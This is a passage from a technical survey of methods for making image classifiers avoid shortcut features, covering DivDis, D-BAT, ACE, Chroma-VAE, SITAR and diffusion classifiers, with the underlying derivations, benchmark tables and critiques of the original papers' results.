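Suppose that one head always recognises the bird and the other always recognises the background, and that both classes and both backgrounds are equally common. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of target images for which the bird head outputs $a$ and the background head outputs $b$. Their mutual information in bits is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

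If the four groups are balanced, each $p(a,b)$ and each product $p(a)\,p(b)$ equals 0.25. Every logarithm is then zero, which makes the mutual information zero. The pair of heads that DivDis is supposed to find therefore has the lowest possible penalty.

If bird and background agree on 95% of the target images, as in the Waterbirds training set, the two matching combinations have a share of 0.475 each and the other two 0.025 each:

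$$I = 0.95 \log_2 \frac{0.475}{0.25} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.025}{0.25} \approx 0.88 - 0.17 = 0.71 \text{ bits}.$$

The maximum is 1 bit, so training now penalises the correct pair of heads heavily. To become independent of the bird head, the other head would have to disagree with it on half of the images instead of 5%. It could do so only by misclassifying nearly half of the images with the usual pairing. Those images resemble the training images, on which the classification loss penalises wrong answers, so lowering one term of the loss raises another, and the result depends on $\lambda_1$.

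### Choosing a head with a few labels

Lee and colleagues rank the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ, label the top $m$ images, and keep the head with the highest accuracy on them. They use $m = 16$ unless they state otherwise. If one head uses only the bird and the other only the background, a single label is enough to choose between them, as with the cow in the desert.

Real heads don't follow the bird rule or the background rule perfectly. Suppose the better head is right on 90% of the images where the two heads disagree, and we label a random sample of those images. If we choose the head that matches most of the labels, we pick the better one with a probability of 90% after one label, 97.2% after three and 99.1% after five. Sampling from all target images takes more labels, because the two rules give different answers on only some of them. They differ on half of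 the images in a balanced target set, but on only one in 20 if the correlation is 95%.

A person may also be able to choose the right head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on the Dominoes variant with vehicles and drew heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. On a training image, both heads gave the same answer, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle defines the class can pick the right head from those heatmaps.

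### Results of DivDis

Lee and colleagues made the correlation complete by removing the minority groups from the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets. They used the original validation images, without labels, as the target set. On this version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, while an ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8%. Using target labels to choose the better of those two networks raised accuracy only to 36.0%, since labels help little when both networks have learned the same shortcut.

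They then gave DivDis and two other methods between 4 and 128 labelled target images. One of the other methods was DFR, and the other added minority images to the training set and ran ERM. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either of them with 128. DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two trained heads, which is easier than estimating the weights of a whole last layer, as DFR does. DivDis also trained on the unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not use.

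DivDis's advantage may not last once more labels are available, since DFR reached 89.9% with balanced subsets of 224 images in Kirichenko and colleagues' somewhat different set-up. Anyone who can label a few dozen images from each minority group needs DivDis less.

On the original Waterbirds, where 5% of the images break the correlation, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% when Lee and colleagues tuned it by that metric and 81.0% when they tuned it by average accuracy, which needs no background annotations. JTT fell by 24 points when they switched to tuning by average accuracy. Across a grid of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ values, settings with high average accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution also tended to have high worst-group accuracy on the target. Tuning may therefore not need target labels, though the 81.0% figure comes from tuning on labelled target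 images.

Results on CelebA were less favourable. Worst-group accuracy was 55.0% with either way of tuning, which is better than JTT tuned by average accuracy (40.6%) but far below JTT tuned with group labels (81.1%). Dependence between hair colour and gender is unlikely to be the main reason for the weaker results. Their mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, calculated from the counts of the four training groups, and the validation set has a similar skew.

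Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a naturally occurring shift, using the Camelyon17 tissue images from several hospitals. They used 455,954 labelled images and 600,030 unlabelled ones from a hospital outside the training set. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy at a new hospital. The best of five other methods that use unlabelled images was NoisyStudent, which trains on a network's own predictions and reached 86.7%.

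### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at the same time and called it D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. It trains separate networks one after another, where DivDis trains heads on a shared extractor together. The initial network $h_1$ comes from ordinary ERM and will usually have learned the shortcut. The next one, $h_2$, has to fit the training labels and also disagree with $h_1$ on each unlabelled image $\tilde{x}$. For two classes, the added loss is

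$$\mathcal{A}_{\tilde{x}}(h_1, h_2) = -\log\Big(p_1^{(0)} p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)} p_2^{(0)}\Big),$$

where $p_i^{(y)}$ is the probability that network $i$ assigns to class $y$. The bracket is the probability that the two networks give different answers if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both assign 0.95 to "waterbird", the loss is 2.35, and if one assigns 0.95 and the other 0.05, it is 0.10. The loss is a sum over single images, so it is well defined on small batches, whereas mutual information requires an estimate of how often each combination of answers occurs.

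D-BAT rests on a worst-case argument. Nobody knows the correct labels of the unlabelled images, but if some classifier is right on both the training and target distributions, it is among those that fit the training labels. The error of $h_1$ on the target distribution is therefore at most its disagreement with whichever of those classifiers disagrees with it most. D-BAT trains $h_2$ to try to find that classifier. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if $h_1$ classifies by background, $h_2$ learns to classify by bird, provided that bird and background are completely correlated in training and the unlabelled images contain only the two combinations missing from the training set.

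Their experiments gave the following test accuracies, in per cent. In this version of ColoredMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test set. In both Dominoes variants, the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the label in training.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
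| Dominoes, clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Dominoes, vehicles | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The last column shows that the unlabelled images don't have to contain the task's classes. For the clothing variant, Pagliardini and colleagues made the unlabelled images by combining the digits 0 and 1 with garments other than coats and dresses. For ColoredMNIST, they trained on the digits 0 to 4 and used 5 to 9 in random colours as the unlabelled set (ERM scored 27.1% on this smaller task). The same approach gained only 8 points on vehicles, the hardest core feature to learn.

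These results depend on labelled images without the training correlation. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the better of the two networks by validation accuracy, and on the synthetic datasets the spurious attribute was random in the validation images. They also used validation accuracy to choose the weight of the disagreement term, which was 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.000001 on Camelyon17. They explain that a large weight can force $h_2$ to make errors when $h_1$ is already right on most of the unlabelled images.

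With D-BAT, $h_2$ can also learn a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, say because they come from a different camera, $h_2$ can keep the background rule on the training images and reverse it on the unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when detecting the source of an image is easier than learning another feature.

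### How the mix of unlabelled images changes the result

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, but their disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from the choice of unlabelled data. In Pagliardini and colleagues' two-dimensional example, the unlabelled points all lie where the two correct rules give opposite answers. The rules then have maximal mutual information, and minimising it leads to a diagonal boundary that mixes both features. Lee and colleagues used target points from all four combinations of the rules' answers, for which minimising mutual information favours the correct pair.

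The table gives the penalties on the correct pair from above, the bird head and the background head, for different target sets. Classes and backgrounds are again equally common.

| Target images with the usual pairing | Mutual information, penalised by DivDis | Images on which the heads agree, penalised by D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 0% |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 25% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 75% |
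| 95% | 0.71 bits | 95% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% |

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this dependence in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They call the share in the left-hand column the spurious ratio. For their two-dimensional task, they proved that D-BAT finds the correct rule at a ratio of 0 and that a sequential version of DivDis finds it at 0.5. At 0.5, D-BAT returns the shortcut with its answers reversed, which gives the useless pair Lee and colleagues had warned of.

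They then trained small networks on the Dominoes variant with vehicles, keeping the correlation in the training set complete and changing only the pairing in the unlabelled images. D-BAT again did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower, and changing the weight of the diversity term or adding heads did not make up for the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1, because at 1 no unlabelled image separates the two rules.

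Benoit and colleagues also found that the methods work only if the network already tends to learn the right kind of feature. They proved that, for a target set of $n$ images, there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that are each right on at most half of the images, even though any two of them agree on at most half. Diversity alone therefore can't guarantee a good classifier, even with almost twice as many heads as images.

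The choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference. On Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the best and second-best networks were 10 to 20 points apart. The network that did best on ImageNet was not the best on either dataset. On Waterbirds, the second-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with D-BAT and 49.4% with DivDis. With five classifiers instead of two, the figures were 57.1% and 48.4%.

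The best architecture can depend on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from CIFAR-10 in which two different shortcuts each predicted every training label. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network without the usual image-processing layers, tends to learn one shortcut, and a ResNet-18 the other. With the same training images throughout, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the perceptron and 56.7% with the ResNet when the unlabelled images reversed the perceptron's shortcut. When they reversed the ResNet's shortcut, it reached 55.4% with the perceptron and 77.0% with the ResNet. D-BAT evidently needs unlabelled images that contradict the shortcut its initial network has learned.

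### Disagreeing on selected images

The obvious remedy is to demand disagreement only on some of the unlabelled images. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, do this with a method whose name stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The user states a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of target images on which the two rules differ, which is one minus the spurious ratio. With two heads and $N_T$ unlabelled images, each training step then goes as follows:

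1. For every unlabelled image, compute the probability that head 1 outputs 0 and head 2 outputs 1, $p_1(0 \mid x)\,p_2(1 \mid x)$, and the probability of the reverse.
2. For each of the two combinations, select the $k = \lfloor N_T\, \bar{r}_g \rfloor$ images with the highest probability, where $\bar{r}_g$ is the lower bound for that combination.
3. Treat the combination as if it were the correct pair of labels for those images, and train both heads on them as well as on the labelled source images.

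With 1,000 unlabelled images and a 10% bound split equally between the two directions of disagreement, the heads have to disagree on 50 images in each direction. The other 900 add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them. In practice, the bound starts at zero and rises during training, and the method selects images within each batch.

An equal division would work poorly on Waterbirds, because landbirds on water make up about 40% of the balanced target set and waterbirds on land about 10%. Reserving 25% for each combination would force the heads to disagree on many images where the correct rules agree. For such datasets, Daniels and colleagues pool the two combinations and select the most probable cases overall.

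The correct pair of rules provably has the lowest possible ACE loss if and only if no bound exceeds the true share of images in its combination. The correct pair has the lowest possible DivDis loss only at the mix rate at which the two rules are independent, which is 0.5 for balanced classes, and the lowest possible D-BAT loss only at a mix rate of 1. This doesn't guarantee that training finds the correct pair, because other pairs may have an equally low loss.

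Daniels and colleagues tested the prediction on six datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and two variants of Dominoes. They made the training correlation complete in each dataset and varied the mix rate of the target images from 0.1 to 1. They measured accuracy on both the intended and the spurious attribute, averaged over the datasets. ACE with a bound of 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and poorly at lower ones. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. The researchers used labelled test images to decide which head stood for which attribute, so these results show what the heads had learned but don't measure how hard it is to choose one.

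On the original Waterbirds training set, with its 5% of exceptions, the accuracies in per cent were as follows:

| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
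| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |

Daniels and colleagues describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than DivDis's in one place and as comparable in another. The spread between runs supports "comparable". ACE's clear gain is in the background column, which shows that its other head had learned the background as a separate concept. All the worst-group figures are well below the 85.6% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis, and D-BAT's average is far below the 88.7% that Pagliardini and colleagues reported. Differences in tuning may account for much of these gaps, since Daniels and colleagues selected D-BAT models by accuracy on the source distribution, without target labels.

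ACE still needs a good value for the bound. Daniels and colleagues propose training with several bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably increase the loss on held-out images, because a bound above the true mix rate forces the heads to disagree where the correct rules agree. This gave a very strong signal on synthetic datasets and a moderate one on realistic ones. However, they knew the true mix rate and the test results when they set the threshold for a noticeable increase, so the threshold is unproven on new datasets. The heads may also learn to disagree about a feature irrelevant to the task.

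### When suitable unlabelled images are available

Medical imaging is the most plausible case. A hospital that plans to introduce a classifier usually has an archive of its own scans, and a pathologist can label the few on which the heads disagree. The same applies to wildlife cameras that have been running for a season. But developers who release a classifier for anyone to use can't collect all the relevant images, because they don't know everywhere it will be used.

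Target images are also not enough if they have the same skew as the training images. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced by design, whereas photographs from a real lake would mostly show waterbirds on water. If 95% of those photographs had the usual pairing of bird and background, the mix rate would be 0.05, below the lowest value Daniels and colleagues tested and below both their bounds.

Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting unlabelled images with a suitable spurious ratio, or combining the losses of DivDis and D-BAT according to an estimate of the ratio. Both options require some knowledge of the shortcut. Someone who can sort the images by background could instead label the unusual ones and refit the last layer. Unlabelled images are therefore most useful when nobody has identified the shortcut but there is reason to think it is weaker at the new site.

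*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) modifies D-BAT so that it no longer needs a separate unlabelled set. The method can then be used when no target images exist, but it loses the main benefit those images provide when the shortcut and the label are perfectly correlated in the training data.

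## Can a generative model separate the shortcut from the rest of the image?

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Yang and colleagues designed Chroma-VAE for cases where no such images are available. It learns a description of each image that leaves out the shortcut, then classifies from that description. Training uses no group labels or target images. Instead, the method assumes that a shortcut takes little information to encode, so a network that has to predict the label will encode the shortcut first.

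### The split latent vector

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent vector $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an image. For each number in $z$ the encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and training draws the number from the normal distribution with those values. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

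$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is large when the rebuilt image matches the original. The other term measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z \mid x)$ is from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$, which is the same for every image. It penalizes passing information about the image to the decoder, because $q(z \mid x)$ can carry that information only by differing from $p(z)$.

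Chroma-VAE divides the latent vector into two parts, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, and attaches a classifier to $z_1$ alone. If $\mu_1(x)$ is the encoder's mean for that part, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \Big( \text{ELBO}(x_i) + \lambda \log p(y_i \mid \mu_1(x_i)) \Big).$$

The factor $\lambda$ compensates for the size of the image term, which covers thousands of pixels while the label term covers one label. The method then has three steps:

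1. Train the encoder, the decoder and the $z_1$ classifier together. The decoder uses both parts of the vector.
2. Discard the $z_1$ classifier and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the label from $\mu_2(x)$, the mean for the other part, and use it for new images.

If the premise holds, $z_1$ encodes the shortcut, because that is the easiest way to predict the labels. The decoder can then get the shortcut from $z_1$, which leaves $z_2$ to encode the rest of the image, including the core feature.

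The user sets two hyperparameters, the length of $z$ and the fraction $z_p = \dim(z_1)/\dim(z)$. Yang and colleagues advise making $z$ long enough for good reconstructions and then keeping $z_p$ small, so that the core feature does not go into $z_1$ too. $z_1$ had 8 of the 32 numbers in $z$ on ColoredMNIST and half of them on the other datasets (64 of 128 for CelebA and the X-rays, 4 of 8 for Dominoes). A lack of space therefore probably isn't what kept the core feature out of $z_1$.

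### The blue patch

To test the premise, Yang and colleagues pasted a blue square of 10 × 10 pixels onto 90% of the images of blond people in CelebA and onto no others. They trained an ordinary classifier to recognise blond hair, froze it, and then trained a decoder to rebuild the images from the classifier's hidden layer. The rebuilt images showed the square in sharp detail, but the people with a square all had nearly the same face, because the hidden layer had kept little information besides the square.

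They also varied the width of the hidden layer between 4, 32 and 128 numbers. Heatmaps of the pixels behind the prediction showed that the narrowest network was the most likely to focus only on the patch, while wider ones also used other regions.

With the split vector, the patch went mostly into $z_1$. When the researchers kept $z_1$ and replaced $z_2$ with random noise, the decoder produced different faces, all with the patch. When they kept $z_2$ and replaced $z_1$, the decoder produced the original face, sometimes with a patch and sometimes without. They call such images partial reconstructions.

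The table gives the percentage accuracy of several classifiers on three versions of the test images. Yang and colleagues treat the reference classifier as invariant to the patch.

| Method | Patch on all blond people | No patches | Patch on all other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95.6 | 94.6 | 92.1 |
| ERM | 99.8 | 90.9 | 4.5 |
| JTT | 99.6 | 92.8 | 6.5 |
| Chroma-VAE | 95.6 | 91.8 | 87.2 |

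The 87.2% is only slightly better than the 86.7% that a classifier would score in every column by always outputting "not blond", since only 13.3% of the CelebA test images show blond people. The differences between columns are more informative. Only the images of blond people change between the first two columns, so Chroma-VAE's loss of 3.8 points means that its accuracy on those images was about 28 percentage points higher when they had a patch. The same calculation gives 67 points for ERM and 8 for the reference. Chroma-VAE relied on the patch considerably less than ERM did, but $z_2$ still contained some information about it.

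### Digits with reversed colours

In ColoredMNIST, colour agrees with the noisy training label 90% of the time and the digit 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues obtained these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Colours as in training | Colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for a classifier that uses only the digit | 75 | 75 |
| Classifier trained on black-and-white digits | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| ERM | 87.8 | 17.8 |
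| JTT | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on $z_1$ | 89.0 | 14.5 |
| Chroma-VAE, classifier on $z_2$ | 72.5 | 72.4 |

The $z_2$ classifier does equally well on both versions and comes close to the ceiling, while the $z_1$ classifier behaves like ERM. The colour evidently ended up in $z_1$, as the premise predicts.

Part of the lead over JTT probably comes from better resistance to label noise. The classifier trained on black-and-white digits could not use colour, yet it stayed more than 9 points below the ceiling, probably because a quarter of the labels are wrong and a neural network can memorise them. For the $z_2$ classifier, Yang and colleagues got their best result with k-nearest neighbours, which gives an image the most common label among the $k$ training images with the closest vectors. They set $k = \sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training images, or about 245 for MNIST's 60,000, and a vote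 among that many neighbours averages out the wrong labels. A fair comparison would give JTT's features the same protection against label noise.

### Complete correlation and X-rays

For CelebA and Dominoes, Yang and colleagues used the harder setting of Lee and colleagues and removed both minority groups from the training set. They kept the minority groups in the chest X-ray training set. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

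| Task | Measure | ERM | JTT | Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Average | 64.2 | 65.3 | 82.0 |
| | Worst group | 29.4 | 28.3 | 54.4 |
| CelebA, attractive | Average | 62.5 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| | Worst group | 21.5 | 30.0 | 53.1 |
| Dominoes, clothing | Average | 50.4 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| | Worst group | 0.6 | 0.8 | 73.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Average | 85.0 | 64.2 | 59.9 |
| | Worst group | 10.3 | 52.3 | 57.8 |

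*Just Train Twice* (JTT) did no better than ERM on the blond hair task or Dominoes. Its error set cannot contain any minority images here, only unusual images from the majority groups. Repeating those images helped somewhat on the "attractive" task, but worst-group accuracy was still only 30.0%.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) found the same limit in *Shortcut Invariance*. The network they trained with JTT scored 61.2% on ColoredMNIST images with a changed colour pairing when 90% of the training images had the usual colour, and 0% when all of them did. On Waterbirds without minority groups, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 18.8%, compared with 23.9% for ERM.

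Yang and colleagues argue that Chroma-VAE works better when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label, because the shortcut is then more likely to be the easiest way to predict the label. If so, Chroma-VAE would complement methods that need minority images. They do not test this claim by varying the correlation within one dataset.

On the X-rays, Chroma-VAE had the highest worst-group accuracy (57.8%) and the lowest average accuracy (59.9%). The classifier was right on roughly six scans in ten in every group, compared with five in ten for random guessing between two classes. It had stopped using the source of the scan but had learned little about pneumonia to use instead. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the VAE is unlikely to model X-rays well and so loses features that matter for the diagnosis. They call this reliance on the VAE a limitation of the method and suggest stronger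 generative models, such as diffusion models.

### Nothing in the loss keeps the shortcut out of $z_2$

No term in the loss specifically penalises $z_2$ for containing the shortcut. The KL term discourages storing a colour in $z_2$ when the decoder can already get it from $z_1$, because the repetition doesn't improve the reconstruction. But repeating a yes-or-no attribute can add as little as $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to the loss, which is small next to an error summed over thousands of pixels.

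Under complete correlation, $z_2$ cannot even be statistically independent of the shortcut. If the shortcut $s$ equals the label $y$ on every training image, then

$$I(z_2; s) = I(z_2; y),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information in the training distribution. A vector with no information about the shortcut would have none about the label, and the final classifier would have nothing to learn. What the method needs is that $z_2$ stays the same when only the shortcut in an image changes, which is a form of counterfactual invariance. Yang and colleagues checked something close to this on ColoredMNIST by flipping the colour of every training image. The numbers in $z_2$ changed less than those in $z_1$. Such a check requires someone who knows the shortcut and can edit it.

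Pal and colleagues argue that Chroma-VAE only scales the shortcut down in $z_2$, and that using k-nearest neighbours hides this. Suppose $z_2$ contains the digit's class as ±1 and the colour as ±0.1. Logistic regression without a penalty can undo the scaling by giving the digit a weight of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ and the colour a weight of $10 \ln 9 = 22$. The colour then contributes 2.20 to the score and outweighs the digit whenever they disagree. K-nearest neighbours has no weights to adjust, and changing the colour moves an image by only 0.2, less than ordinary differences in handwriting would, so its neighbours include digits of both colours.

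Pal and colleagues report that most of Chroma-VAE's robustness disappeared when they used logistic regression or a small neural network on $z_2$. They give no figures, but the blue-patch results also suggest that some of the shortcut remains in $z_2$. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, describe the choice of classifier as flexible.

A stronger KL term does not solve the problem. Multiplying that term by a number $\beta$ above 1 is a common way to encourage a VAE to keep independent factors in separate dimensions. On reversed colours, Chroma-VAE's accuracy fell from 72.4% at $\beta = 1$ to 62.8% at $\beta = 10$ and 49.4% at $\beta = 100$. The larger penalty on information probably removed the digit from $z_2$, since accuracy on the original colours fell just as far, to 63.1% and 50.6%. Yang and colleagues instead suspect that colour and digit cannot be disentangled because both correlate with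 the label, but colour leaking into $z_2$ would have raised accuracy on the original colours towards 90%.

A more direct remedy is to penalise dependence between the two parts of the latent vector. The benchmark *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) covers methods that do this, with one part predicting the disease and the other predicting the confounding attribute, which requires labels for the attribute. Combining such a method with changes to the training data worked better than either did alone.

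### When the shortcut is not the simpler feature

Yang and colleagues explain their premise by the information bottleneck, the idea that a network keeps only as much information about the image as it needs to predict the label. This idea alone cannot explain a preference for the shortcut, because "water or land" and "waterbird or landbird" each take one bit, and under complete correlation the two bits are equal on every training image. The preference must come from how hard each bit is to compute from the pixels.

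Marty and colleagues measure that difficulty by how quickly a network learns. If $p_i$ is the predictor after training on the first $i-1$ images and $p_N$ the final one, they estimate the description length of the final predictor as

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \log p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_i(y_i \mid x_i) \Big),$$

the total extra loss on new images while the network is still learning. A rule that the network picks up from a few examples has a short description. By this measure the watermark in one of their experiments was more complex than the digit, although it revealed the label more reliably.

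Chroma-VAE would then have the opposite of its intended effect. It would put the digit into $z_1$, and the final classifier would have to rely on the watermark in $z_2$ to predict the label. If the correlation is incomplete and there is plenty of data, both features may go into $z_1$, because using both lowers the classification loss. This happened on ColoredMNIST when $z_1$ had too large a share of the vector.

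Yang and colleagues also concede that a shortcut may contain a lot of information, and give the background in Waterbirds as an example. The $z_1$ classifier only needs to detect whether there is water, but the decoder also needs the waves, reeds and reflections to reconstruct the image. If $z_2$ encodes any of these details, the final classifier can use them to infer the background.

Pal and colleagues tested Chroma-VAE on Waterbirds without minority groups, at 64 × 64 pixels. Its worst-group accuracy was 11.2%, about half of ERM's 23.9%, which they attribute to the richness of the background. The low figure may instead come largely from a preference for the more common class, which a vote among neighbours tends to produce. Chroma-VAE's average accuracy of 70.5% fits this explanation better, because on this test set a classifier that always output "landbird" would average 77.8%, while one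 that used only the background would average 50%.

Chroma-VAE's results on Camelyon17 are clearer evidence that it loses core features. It scored 74.5% on tissue images from new hospitals, compared with 81.6% for ERM, and was also 13 points behind ERM on the hospitals in the training set. Pal and colleagues' CelebA figures for Chroma-VAE exactly match the original figures and are reported without a spread, so they are not an independent replication.

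Pal and colleagues' own method, SITAR, keeps the whole latent vector and makes the classifier less sensitive to dimensions suspected of encoding the shortcut. For each dimension $j$, it computes the correlation with the label, $v_j = |\text{corr}(\mu_j, y)|$, and adds random noise in proportion to $v_j$ during training. The classifier must predict the correct label despite the noise and change its output as little as possible. When the training data had no minority groups, SITAR's worst-group accuracy was 58.9% on blond hair, 61.0% on "attractive" and 31.0% on Waterbirds. It reached 87.3% on Waterbirds when they used an ImageNet network, kept the minority images in training and selected the model by worst-group validation accuracy.

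SITAR replaces the compression premise with the assumption that shortcut dimensions correlate more strongly with the label than core dimensions do. If the core feature correlates more strongly, the noise falls mainly on it.

### Tuning by eye

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that tuning Chroma-VAE technically requires validation group labels, but say that in practice the user can instead look at partial reconstructions and choose a setting at which $z_1$ determines the shortcut and $z_2$ the rest. This works only if the shortcut is visible and the user knows what to look for. In CelebA, the user has to decide that gender belongs in $z_1$ and hair colour in $z_2$. Someone who knows this could also label the background or gender in about a hundred validation images, which was enough to tune JTT on Waterbirds.

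For unknown shortcuts, the paper relies on the method being fairly insensitive to its settings and suggests tuning by average accuracy. Tuning this way is risky if the validation images have the same skew as the training images. On ColoredMNIST, the $z_2$ classifier scored 72.5% on the original colours, while a version with all the colour information left in $z_2$ could score about 89%, so tuning by average accuracy would select the version that had failed to remove the shortcut.

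Inspection may be more useful for discovering shortcuts than for tuning. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) describes a method that trains a VAE and inspects its latent dimensions. Pal and colleagues point out that a person still has to judge which dimensions represent a shortcut.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts by themselves?

Yang and colleagues found that generative training alone is not enough to avoid shortcuts, even though it makes a network model the whole image. On reversed colours, a VAE with a classifier on its whole latent vector scored 13.2%, and a classifier trained afterwards on the latent vectors of an unsupervised VAE scored 11.4%. Both did worse than ERM.

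Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, came to the opposite conclusion. Their classifier learns what images of each class look like, $p(x \mid y)$, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\,p(y).$$

The image classifier uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. It adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image, has the network predict that noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error $\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, y) - \epsilon \rVert^2$, where $x_t$ is the noisy image and $y$ is the class.

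The table gives the percentage accuracy on ordinary test images, then on the worst group or, for Camelyon17, on images from a new hospital. Li and colleagues trained all the classifiers from scratch and tuned them without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.8 / 32.2 | 92.4 / 50.5 | 95.2 / 78.3 |
| JTT | 88.1 / 32.9 | 91.9 / 42.1 | 88.1 / 65.8 |
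| ERM with balanced classes | 90.8 / 31.6 | 94.1 / 68.9 | 95.2 / 78.3 |
| Diffusion classifier | 96.8 / 79.4 | 91.2 / 69.4 | 98.3 / 90.8 |

The evidence varies by dataset. On CelebA, balancing the classes gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as the diffusion classifier. On Waterbirds the gain is very large, but the diffusion model works on images compressed by a VAE that was pretrained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that VAE with a simple compression fitted to Waterbirds alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice ERM's figure. On Camelyon17 the simpler compression reached 93.8% accuracy on the new hospital, better than the pretrained VAE, so pretraining does not explain that result.

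The two papers disagree only about class-conditional models, which model the input given its label, $p(x \mid y)$. They agree about hybrids such as Yang and colleagues' VAE classifiers, which model both the input, $p(x)$, and the label given the input, $p(y \mid x)$. Li and colleagues tested a similar combination on online comments and found that adding $p(x)$ to ordinary training barely changed worst-group accuracy (35.4% compared with 35.7%), while modelling $p(x \mid y)$ raised it to 61.4%.

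Yang and colleagues tested one such model on the blue patch. Its accuracy was 4.0% when the patch was on everyone except the blond people. A perfect model of the training images would have failed too. No training image of a person with other hair has a patch, so $p(x \mid \text{not blond})$ is zero for every patched image, however dark the hair. Such a model could correctly classify only the unpatched blond people, who make up 13.3% of the test images, so its accuracy could be at most 13.3%. One of the published figures also looks wrong. Removing the patches from the blond test images reportedly lowered the tested model's accuracy from 93.5% to 61.2%, but changing 13.3% of the images can lower accuracy by at most 13.3 percentage points.

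ColoredMNIST is similar, because colour predicts the training label better than the digit does. In the Waterbirds images that Li and colleagues used, the bird always determines the label, and the background matches the bird in all but 5% of images. A water background therefore favours "waterbird" by only $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ in log-probability, which clear evidence from the bird can outweigh.

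Li and colleagues' analysis of a simple generative classifier, linear discriminant analysis, leads to the same distinction. The core feature is $y$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the spurious feature is $By$ with probability $\rho$ and $-By$ otherwise. With unlimited data, one can work out that their contributions to the score have the sizes

$$\text{core: } \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \frac{2\rho - 1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

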